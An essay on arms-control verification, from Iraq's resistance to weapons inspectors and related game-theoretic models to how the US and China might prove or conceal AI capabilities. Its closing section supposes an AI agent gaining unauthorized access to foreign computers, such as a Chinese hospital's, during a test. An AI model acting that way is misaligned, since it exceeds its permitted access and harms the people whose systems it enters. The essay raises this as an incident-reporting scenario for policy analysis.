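Much of the evidence comes from what Saddam said after his capture. A prisoner awaiting trial might rather say he had been protecting Iraq from Iran than admit he had been afraid of his own people. *Beware of Dog* finds the Iran explanation feasible, but the essay relies on Saddam's own statements to FBI interrogators. *Regime Strategic Intent* warns that detainees were worried about prosecution and often avoided sensitive subjects.

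### Protecting Saddam from a coup

The other explanation is that Saddam feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, defend this view with evidence Gregory Koblentz assembled in *Saddam versus the Inspectors* (2018). The United States was secretly helping Saddam's opponents in Iraq. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

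The inspectors most wanted to see the places that Saddam most needed to protect. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and he had built so many partly to stop assassins from finding him. The Special Security Organization, which had hidden the weapons programs, was also responsible for his personal safety and ran a laboratory that tested his food. Inspectors who learned how it hid documents might also learn how it kept his location secret.

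On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected to that security. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) reports an officer's claim that, after 1995, Iraq blocked inspectors only when it saw a direct threat to Saddam. The claim is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern.

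The tapes are better evidence than Saddam's later explanations because he made the recordings for his own use. The pattern of obstruction is less conclusive, since a government with real weapons might have hidden them in the same places. Some American intelligence analysts suggested at the time that Iraq was worried about the regime's security, but senior officials saw each refusal as a sign of hidden weapons.

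Coe and Vaynman write that Koblentz found no evidence for the Iran explanation and ample evidence against it. "No evidence" seems too strong, given Duelfer's testimony and the reported conversation with the inner circle. The two explanations are largely compatible, since turning inspectors away from a palace could both keep the CIA out and leave Iran unsure whether Iraq had disarmed. Fear of a coup better explains which sites Saddam blocked in the late 1990s, while the wish to deter enemies better explains why he refused to remove all doubt.

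Saddam's fear of a coup and his fear of Iran call for different solutions. If inspectors could have confirmed that Iraq was unarmed without learning anything about the palaces, they would have addressed his fear of a coup, but Iran would still have found out that he was unarmed.

### Why an unarmed state might refuse inspectors

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the answer alone can be dangerous. A small power secretly decides whether to invest in weapons, and the investment may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who cost little and never make mistakes. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a "dove", who would not attack, a "hawk", who would attack whether or not the small power had weapons, or an "opportunist", who would attack only if the small power was unarmed.

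Suppose an opportunist gains 4 from attacking a small power but loses 10 if the small power has weapons to defend itself with. The opportunist also loses 3 on average if it leaves an armed small power alone, because that power's leader might be a "crazy" type who would share the weapons with terrorists.

| Big power's choice | Small power is armed | Small power is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4 − 10 = −6 | 4 |
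| Do not attack | −3 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the small power is armed, attacking is worth 4 − 10p and holding back is worth −3p. The opportunist therefore attacks if p is below 4/7, or about 57 percent. An unarmed small power is safe as long as the opportunist thinks the chance that it is armed is higher than that. A perfect inspection would reduce p to zero, and the opportunist would attack. Baliga and Sjöström call the protection that uncertainty gives an unarmed state "deterrence by doubt."

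The doubt has to be reasonable, so some small powers in this position must really be trying to arm. But with ambiguity, fewer of them may need to. If inspections always revealed the truth, a small power would always invest in weapons in the cases the model focuses on, since being unarmed would invite attack. When inspections leave doubt, it can sometimes save the money. The big power may also gain, because it faces fewer armed states.

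This result depends on the cost of the weapons. If they are so expensive that the small power would not build them even under full inspection, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists would rather have inspections so that they know when to attack. Doves and hawks never need the information, so they have no reason to prefer inspections.

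In the unraveling example, car sellers had to prove their quality because buyers assumed the worst about silence. In this model, an armed state may stay silent about its weapons because the big power could take proof of them as a sign that its leader is crazy, and attack for that reason. Armed and unarmed states then both stay silent, so silence doesn't reveal whether a state is armed. This ambiguity is not guaranteed, because the model also has an equilibrium that resembles the car example, in which armed states admit inspectors and a refusal reveals that a state is unarmed.

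Iran fits the opportunist role better than the United States does. American leaders justified the 2003 invasion by saying that Iraq had banned weapons, so believing it probably had them would not have reassured them. Baliga and Sjöström briefly describe a "tough dove", who would leave an unarmed state alone but attack an armed one that might have a crazy leader. Doubt about whether a state is armed can provoke a tough dove into attacking. Saddam may have faced an opportunist and a tough dove at once, but the model has only one big power, and Baliga and Sjöström leave the case of several to future work.

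### When inspections are both necessary and unsafe

Coe and Vaynman ask why states in an arms race rarely agree on the outcome the race would produce, which would save both sides money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, since a state could let the other side inspect everywhere.

In the model, states A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period. B can spend k on arming, which succeeds with probability λ. A can make B an offer or choose a costly conflict, which might be a war or an arms race. Each period's payoff counts for δ times as much as the one before, so the prize is worth 1/(1 − δ) over all time, or 10 if δ is 0.9.

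B can stay closed or accept monitoring. Monitoring raises τ, the chance that A detects an attempt to arm. It may also raise W_o^A, A's value from conflict, because inspectors see targets and weaknesses as well as weapons. In a deal, B does not arm and A makes B better offers, which A withdraws if it catches B cheating.

The transparency requirement is that A must be likely enough to catch B for cheating not to pay:

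δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_p^B).

Here W_n^B is B's value from conflict once it has armed, V_p^B is what B gets if A punishes it, and S is the extra value the deal creates for the two sides together. B's expected loss from cheating is on the left, and its expected gain is on the right.

Suppose that k and λ are both 0.1, W_n^B is 6 and B expects 3 without a deal, a value called V_c^B. Suppose also that A's value from conflict is 5 without inspections. From the conditions that Coe and Vaynman give in their appendix, A would then tolerate B's arming if there were no deal. The deal saves only what B would have spent, which is 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.526. If A punishes cheating by ending the deal, the requirement becomes

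0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.526 ≥ −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (6 − 3),

which gives τ ≥ 0.29. A needs at least a 29 percent chance of detecting an attempt to arm in each period.

The security requirement limits what A may gain from the monitoring:

1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

With the same numbers,

1 + 0.9W_o^A − 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 3) ≤ 10,

so W_o^A can be at most 6.81. Monitoring may therefore raise A's value from conflict from 5 to about 6.8 out of 10, but no further.

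This limit comes from B's option to expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 3.3 = 2.87 to B. The benefits of staying in the deal begin only in the next period, so the deal must be worth at least 2.87/0.9 = 3.19 to B, which leaves at most 6.81 for A. If A could get more than that by using what its inspectors had learned, no division would satisfy both sides.

The two requirements conflict when any weapons would be near other secrets. The table compares two imaginary states, one with few secrets at the relevant sites and one that keeps its leader's bodyguards there.

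| Access for inspectors | Chance of detection | A's conflict value, few secrets | A's conflict value, many secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 percent | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Declared factories | 20 percent | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| All suspected sites | 40 percent | 6.0 | 7.5 |

In both states, inspectors have to visit all suspected sites to reach 29 percent. The first state can allow this because A's conflict value stays below 6.8. The second state cannot allow it, and although it could safely let inspectors into its factories, A would not learn enough from those visits to trust it, so there is no deal.

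If monitoring revealed nothing useful for a conflict, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because even a state that could arm very quickly could offer perfect monitoring. The other state, A, would be no slower to respond than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

Coe and Vaynman think the conflict between the two requirements explains why Iraq and the United States never reached a deal. They argue that thorough enough inspections were possible, since the Survey Group later searched the whole country at modest cost. But the group operated in an occupied country with many of the old leaders in custody, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have achieved while Saddam was in power. And if American leaders wanted him gone regardless of what weapons he had, no inspection system would have satisfied them.

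New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq* credits the UN inspectors with finding Iraq's banned weapons and overseeing their destruction by 1997, despite the obstruction. Iraq disarmed even with the threat to Saddam's security, which at most stopped inspectors from confirming that nothing was left.

### Where the two models differ

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the danger of inspections comes mainly from collateral information, such as the layout of a palace. A perfect proof of compliance would remove that danger. A's value from conflict would be the same as without inspections, and a deal would always exist. Baliga and Sjöström's inspectors already provide such a proof, since they report only whether the small power is armed. An unarmed state still has reason to keep them out, because the report itself puts it at risk.

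The models also differ on whether other states find out that a state has armed. Coe and Vaynman assume that they find out at once, because the armed state wants to use its new strength in bargaining. An unarmed state therefore cannot bluff. In the other model, an armed state may hide its weapons to avoid sanctions or attack, as Israel may have done with its policy of nuclear ambiguity. The better assumption depends on whether a state gains more by revealing its weapons or by hiding them.

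Offering Saddam an inspection that revealed only "armed" or "unarmed" would have been a good test of which fear mattered more to him. He should have accepted if he feared only a coup, and refused if he wanted to keep Iran in doubt. The UN was supposed to offer something a little like this, since its inspectors worked for the Security Council and not for Washington. But Coe and Vaynman note that a third-party monitor protects secrets only if both sides trust it not to pass them on. After the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, Saddam had no reason to trust them, so we cannot infer from his refusals which fear mattered more.

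### Evidence from the interwar years and the Cold War

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open where spies could see it, so the naval treaties did not need inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because factories could quickly switch from making civilian planes to making bombers. Allied supervisors in Germany had shown that inspections could check such limits, but Britain did not want inspectors to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and the head of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

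If a treaty had allowed Britain 1,000 aircraft and it had 400, it could have used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it was below the limit without revealing how far below. Iraq could not have protected itself this way because its limit was zero, so proving compliance would have revealed that it had no banned weapons.

During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could count without inspections. Coe and Vaynman largely credit better satellites for the success of the first SALT agreement in 1972, after a proposed freeze had failed in 1964. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles did need inspections. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its sensitive factories. It later proposed access to only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of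 a banned type but hide the technical details of permitted missiles, much like the information barriers for warheads. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide its incompetence.

The arms races in these two periods and in Iraq account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much better inspections would have saved. Most of the evidence also comes from what officials said while considering or refusing inspections, and military secrecy is a convenient excuse for a government that doesn't want a treaty.

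The Soviet change of mind is harder for the theory to explain. Soviet military secrets were probably about as valuable in 1987 as in 1983, but the country had a new leader, and other scholars consider domestic politics the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman can answer that governments act on how dangerous they think inspections are, and that the inspections themselves had changed. The leadership and the inspections changed at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

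### Other countries that learn the answer

In both models, only one state receives the information, but a verified statement often reaches others. British ministers worried about what France would learn, although France was a friend. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help protect France against a German attack. If inspectors had exposed Britain's weakness, the French might have decided that the promise was worthless.

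Saddam had at least three audiences for any proof that he had disarmed. The United States demanded proof that he had no weapons of mass destruction, but Iran might have taken advantage of his weakness. His opponents at home also had reason to care whether he still had chemical weapons, because his forces had dropped bombs filled with nerve agent on Shia rebels in March 1991. The US Navy had faced a simpler version of this problem when New Zealand wanted to be told that a ship carried no nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union would also hear the answer.

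Giving the proof to the United States in confidence would not have kept it from Iran for long. Suppose Iran thought there was a 50 percent chance that Iraq still had banned weapons. It expected the Security Council to lift the sanctions 90 percent of the time if Iraq had disarmed, and 5 percent of the time if it had not. Once the Council lifted them, Iran would put the chance that Iraq was armed at

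0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 5 percent.

The Council could have avoided this by keeping the sanctions in place, but then Iraq would have gained nothing from its proof.

Some zero-knowledge proofs may be useful here because the verifier cannot use them to convince anyone else. In the example of the colored network, the verifier could have made up the whole record, so showing it to others would prove nothing. If the United States received a proof of this kind, it could not convince Iran by passing it on, unless the two countries had agreed in advance how the United States would choose its questions and Iran could check that it had done so. But Iran might believe American officials without seeing any proof, or draw its own conclusions from how they treated Iraq afterwards.

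If revealing the answer is dangerous, the best protection may be to change what others can do with it. A credible American promise to defend an unarmed Iraq would have made the truth much less useful to Iran. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam in the 1990s, so he would have had little reason to believe such a promise.

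## Verified disclosure or ambiguity about US and Chinese AI capabilities

Saddam Hussein's secret was that he had no weapons of mass destruction, whereas the United States and China both plainly have powerful AI. Each can still hide how advanced its AI is, including what its unreleased models can do, how much compute it can use for the next one, and when that model will be ready. Better proofs might one day let either government show some of this to the other. Whether it should want to depends largely on how its rival would act on the information.

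### A race with and without information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

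A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds 1 point to a team's score, so cutting corners matters less when μ is large and capabilities differ by more.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and e is 0.5. The leader can then afford a safety level of

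0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

To overtake the leader, the follower would have to cut its safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth slightly less than 0.3. Losing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower lets the leader win. If the leader were any safer, the follower would do better by overtaking. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader can't raise its safety above 0.2 without being overtaken, and the race ends in disaster 80 percent of the time.

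If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the largest risks. But a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too, which is rare if capabilities vary a lot. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
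| 1 | 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 | 2 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves. This is of little use to a government deciding what to disclose, because it already knows a good deal about its own program. The last two columns, which are the relevant ones, show that sharing information can make the race safer or more dangerous. According to the paper's abstract, danger increases as teams know more about each other, but the paper's formulas include cases like the third row, where openness makes the race safer.

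The number of teams also matters. If e is 1 and μ is 2, five teams face a risk of about 67 percent whether or not they know one another's capabilities. The United States alone has several frontier developers, so a two-team model may overstate the effect of disclosure between governments.

### When a lead only improves the odds

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, although real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let a state that is behind win some of the time. If k1 and k2 are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

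exp(m × k1) / (exp(m × k1) + exp(m × k2)).

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 88 percent of the time if m is 10, and almost always if m is 50.

When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only if the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, making capabilities public reduces the risk. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser affects safety more relative to the winner.

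According to the paper, decisiveness is probably low when researchers must try many ideas to find one that works, and high when a new technology iterates on an existing one. Frontier AI arguably fits both descriptions. Telling a close rival about the next big advance could be dangerous if it comes from a larger version of a familiar training run, but might calm both sides if it depends on an unpredictable discovery. Neither government can prove to the other which kind of race they are in.

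Both models also assume that public information reveals capability exactly, but a threshold claim is much less precise. Suppose the leader has used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP and thinks its rival's largest run was between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The leader then sees a 50 percent chance that the rival is within a factor of ten. Proof that the rival's run was above 10^26 FLOP raises that chance to 75 percent, and proof that it was below lowers it to zero. So even one yes-or-no answer can push the leader toward racing or relaxing.

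How a state reacts to a large gap may depend on how hostile it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, finds that if the rivals are only moderately adversarial, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in related work by Stafford and others, a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. A hostile government that learns it is far behind might therefore take more risks instead of giving up.

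None of these results shows whether a government should disclose, because the models compare races in which information is available to everyone or to no one. They also leave out war, sabotage and export controls.

### Why a government might prove where it stands

A government that overestimates its rival may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which the Americans rushed partly because they did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. They quote Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Germany could have relieved that fear by proving how little progress it had made, but a country at war has obvious reasons to hide such a weakness from its enemies.

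Disclosure can also make a bargain possible. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the deal prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is of certain sizes. Rivals that disagreed about the gap would have trouble knowing whether such a deal could work.

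The more modest benefit is warning. The agreement Daley describes would let both states continue development but require them to declare large training runs, so surprises would do less damage. A government that expects to hear about its rival's large runs has less need to keep chips in reserve or start an emergency program because of a rumor.

A compute declaration would not prove how capable the resulting model is. Daley points out that more efficient algorithms could let a training run below the threshold produce the capability that worried the other side. Developers can also improve a model's results without a new training run by giving it more computing power when it answers questions. A true declaration could therefore reassure a state that was wrong about who was ahead.

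### Why it might prefer ambiguity

A proven lead could persuade a rival to start a crash program or to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centers. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

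For this kind of deterrence to work, a state has to notice a dangerous project before threatening it, and the project's owner has to believe it will be noticed. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) criticizes the proposal on these grounds in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A state that misreads the signs could overlook the decisive project or attack a harmless one.

Verified statements might reduce both errors, but whether they would protect the state making them depends on what its rival already believes. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the state succeeded in a bid for dominance. Sabotage would certainly stop the bid, but the rival would lose 20 through retaliation. The rival would then choose sabotage if it thought the chance of a successful bid was above 20 percent.

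| Rival's estimate before the proof | Verified statement | Estimate afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | No run above the threshold | 3 percent | The rival calls off an attack |
| 10 percent | A run above the threshold | 40 percent | The rival decides to attack |

The estimates are invented. A state with modest plans therefore gains most from proving them when its rival is suspicious. Silence is most useful to a state with a large project and an unworried rival. If states with modest plans routinely provide proof, that silence could become hard to keep up through unraveling, in which rivals infer that a state offering no proof has a large project.

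A project's expected completion date could provoke a rival as much as its existence. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time until a state finishes arming predicts preventive war better than the fact that it is arming. Repeated compute attestations, as in the earlier example of two threshold crossings, would give a rival such an estimate.

Nuclear deterrence also tolerates more uncertainty. It relies on a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss, whereas a state that relies on MAIM has to act while the evidence about its rival's AI progress is still incomplete. That rival may also have nuclear weapons, so it might reasonably doubt that the state would carry out its threat and keep building.

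A state that is behind has different reasons for silence. If its rival knew it was behind, the rival could press it for concessions or try to keep it there, much as Saddam expected his enemies to exploit proof that he was unarmed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), who argue that states keep their capabilities private to get better bargains, even when this increases the risk of war.

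American chip policy gives China a concrete reason to worry about what verification would reveal. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Four days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in making its own. Verified records of Chinese chip use could show the US government where the restrictions hurt most and which ones Chinese companies had gotten around.

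### When the leader has no reason to join

Daley thinks his agreement is plausible only if both states expect to keep developing AI and neither thinks a small lead will turn into a lasting monopoly. The harm from reacting to a surprise must also outweigh the benefit of concealment. If a large lead would give the leading state a durable and decisive advantage, warning the other side would weaken that advantage. The trailing state might welcome the agreement, but the leader would have little reason to sign it.

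Even a small chance of a monopoly could be enough to keep the leader out. Suppose that it values a lasting monopoly at 100 and has a chance q of getting one if it conceals its progress. If it fails, the surprised rival reacts in a way that costs the leader 10. Suppose also that joining the agreement is worth 0. The leader prefers concealment if

100q > 10 × (1 − q),

which means any q above about 9 percent. A government that hears from its own AI companies that superintelligence is a few years away could easily believe its chances are better than that.

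An agreement might be easiest to sign while neither the US nor China is sure who is ahead. But its first reports could reveal the leader and give that state a reason to leave. A minimum term or a penalty for leaving would help only if the leader valued the agreement enough to respect it.

### How fear of spying leads to demands for access

Even states that want an agreement can fail to reach one. Daley describes a feedback loop that starts when one state fears what its rival could infer from monitoring and restricts the data it will provide. The rival is then less sure that the state is complying. Politicians and officials who have to approve the agreement cite this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and make the first state more afraid of spying.

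Better AI can speed this up, because a system that is good at finding a prohibited training run in a set of records is probably also good at finding other secrets in them. A more capable monitor can therefore make an agreement less likely.

Daley uses the attempt to ban all nuclear tests to show how politics enters. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a measurement. Each government was deciding how much doubt to accept and how much spying to risk. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

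Opponents of a ban also argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Similarly, an opponent of a compute agreement could describe a secret run spread across dozens of small data centers and insist that monitors be able to catch it.

Daley recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods together before their positions harden. An international group of scientists did this for two decades before the 1996 test ban treaty adopted many of its ideas. AI is changing too fast for such a long effort, so he suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. Shared results would make exaggerated claims about evasion harder to defend, though they would not oblige either government to accept any remaining doubt.

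### Control over what a monitor collects

The loop could weaken under what Vaynman, in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, calls "demonstrable control", meaning that the parties can limit what a device collects and the monitored state can confirm that the limits work. For example, the two sides could build a camera with a fixed choice of resolutions and agree which one to use, or decide when it is switched on. Vaynman argues that a state is more likely to accept monitoring under this condition.

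Zero-knowledge proofs meet this condition unusually well because the developer generates the proof and can inspect everything it sends, whereas it can never be sure what a visiting inspector has noticed. But demonstrable control protects only the information that the monitor does not need. Vaynman observes that the trade-off is unavoidable when the same fact both shows compliance and exposes a weakness, as when a state has to reveal where its bases are. A state that is losing the AI race could face this trade-off if it had to show that its largest training run is still below the threshold.

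Satellites and other methods that need no permission avoid the problem, because they collect the same information whether or not there is an agreement. Vaynman expects agreements to become more likely as these methods improve. Since satellites mainly show capacity, they help most with limits on buildings and chips. If states get better at hiding data centers, an agreement will need more intrusive checks.

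*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies are hardest to control through inspections. It compares 24 military technologies on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also deeply integrated, that extra access reveals more about other parts of the military and economy.

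| | Specialized technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles | Warships: inspections reveal too much, but are less necessary |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: intensive inspections are tolerable | Drones and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" |

States failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every technology in the dead zone. They did reach agreements on nuclear technology, because it is specialized enough for them to accept intensive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe look at technology separately from politics, so their table describes obstacles but cannot predict what two particular governments will do.

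A frontier model seems to belong near the dead zone, since a company can sell office workers the same model that an army uses to find flaws in enemy software. A training cluster is easier to observe. Daley places it between missiles and biotechnology because it is a large industrial installation but may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the military at once.

If an agreement required states to declare all large runs, inspectors would not need to tell military runs from civilian ones. The agreement would not address the integration of a state's commercial and military projects, because a declaration would cover both together. Exempting military runs would protect military secrets, but inspectors would then have to decide which runs were military, and a state could claim that any run it wanted to hide was military.

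### Who would receive the information

Proposals that ask a state for similar facts can expose it very differently depending on who receives those facts. China and the United States might each be willing to tell a joint body about a training run but not to tell the other's government.

| Arrangement | First recipient | What a rival government would get |
|---|---|---|
| Daley's agreement | A secretariat that both states govern | Warning of declared runs, and perhaps more through its officials |
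| A public ledger of training steps | Anyone | The pace and rough size of each run |
| EU notification | The European Commission | Nothing directly |
| A 2025 draft agreement | A technical body | Everything the body has, if the rival is the United States |
| US–China incident channel | The other government | Notice of serious incidents |

The 2025 draft would have its technical body pass everything to the United States. American allies might find this little different from the intelligence sharing they already do with Washington. But it would defeat much of the purpose of an international body for China, because the body would protect Chinese information from other members while giving it to China's main competitor. American officials could combine that information with their own intelligence, and the body's rules on how long it kept records would not limit what Washington did with its copy.

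A jointly governed secretariat treats the two states more equally, if each can trust the other's officials there. It also has to deal with countries outside the bargain. Daley notes that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and data centers. These states would have to decide whether to reveal their own computing capacity to two superpowers.

The secretariat could keep the declarations to itself and tell each government only that both states had filed all that were due. This would reveal little about who was ahead, but it would also remove the warning that made the agreement worth signing. If the secretariat published the two states' combined compute, each could subtract its own share to find the other's.

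### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

The two governments have so far agreed on much less than this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI's dangers, but the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

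Interest revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical American and Chinese statements, although the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

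In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump then announced that they would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

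Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements released after the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. "A human approved this operation" is a compliance claim, so a state that keeps its word would lose little if the other side knew it was true. Proving it would be much more sensitive, because the evidence is inside military command systems.

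None of these commitments requires either state to reveal its compute, its unreleased models or how far ahead it thinks it is, which may be why they were possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks. Daley's argument about a confident leader applies to monitoring, which would be a bigger sacrifice for that leader than talks are. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

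Even exchanging test methods could reveal something about a country's AI capabilities. A general procedure for testing a model reveals little about any one system, but a government that suddenly shares a detailed test for a new skill may suggest that one of its models has that skill. The two sides could reveal less by agreeing on a broad list of tests in advance and discussing all of them at every meeting.

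The incident channel could reveal even more. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. He suggests one trigger might be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country, and says the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

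In mid-November, it was still unclear what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. These choices affect what the channel reveals. If Washington reported only incidents that had harmed China, Beijing would often already know about them. If Washington also reported near misses inside American laboratories, it would reveal what unreleased models could do and how often their developers lost control of them.

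If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Washington would want to show quickly that this was an accident. The best evidence would be the agent's instructions and activity logs, but these would also expose the model's abilities and the developer's methods. If Beijing asked about the intrusion first, it would reveal that it had detected it and traced it to the United States, much as an American complaint about telemetry would have revealed what American antennas could pick up.

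Developers could prepare for this by cryptographically committing to their agents' instructions and logs before each test. After an incident, the developer could reveal only the instructions, or prove that they named no Chinese target, and keep the rest sealed. Beijing would still have to decide whether the agent had acted alone or on orders that were not in the records.
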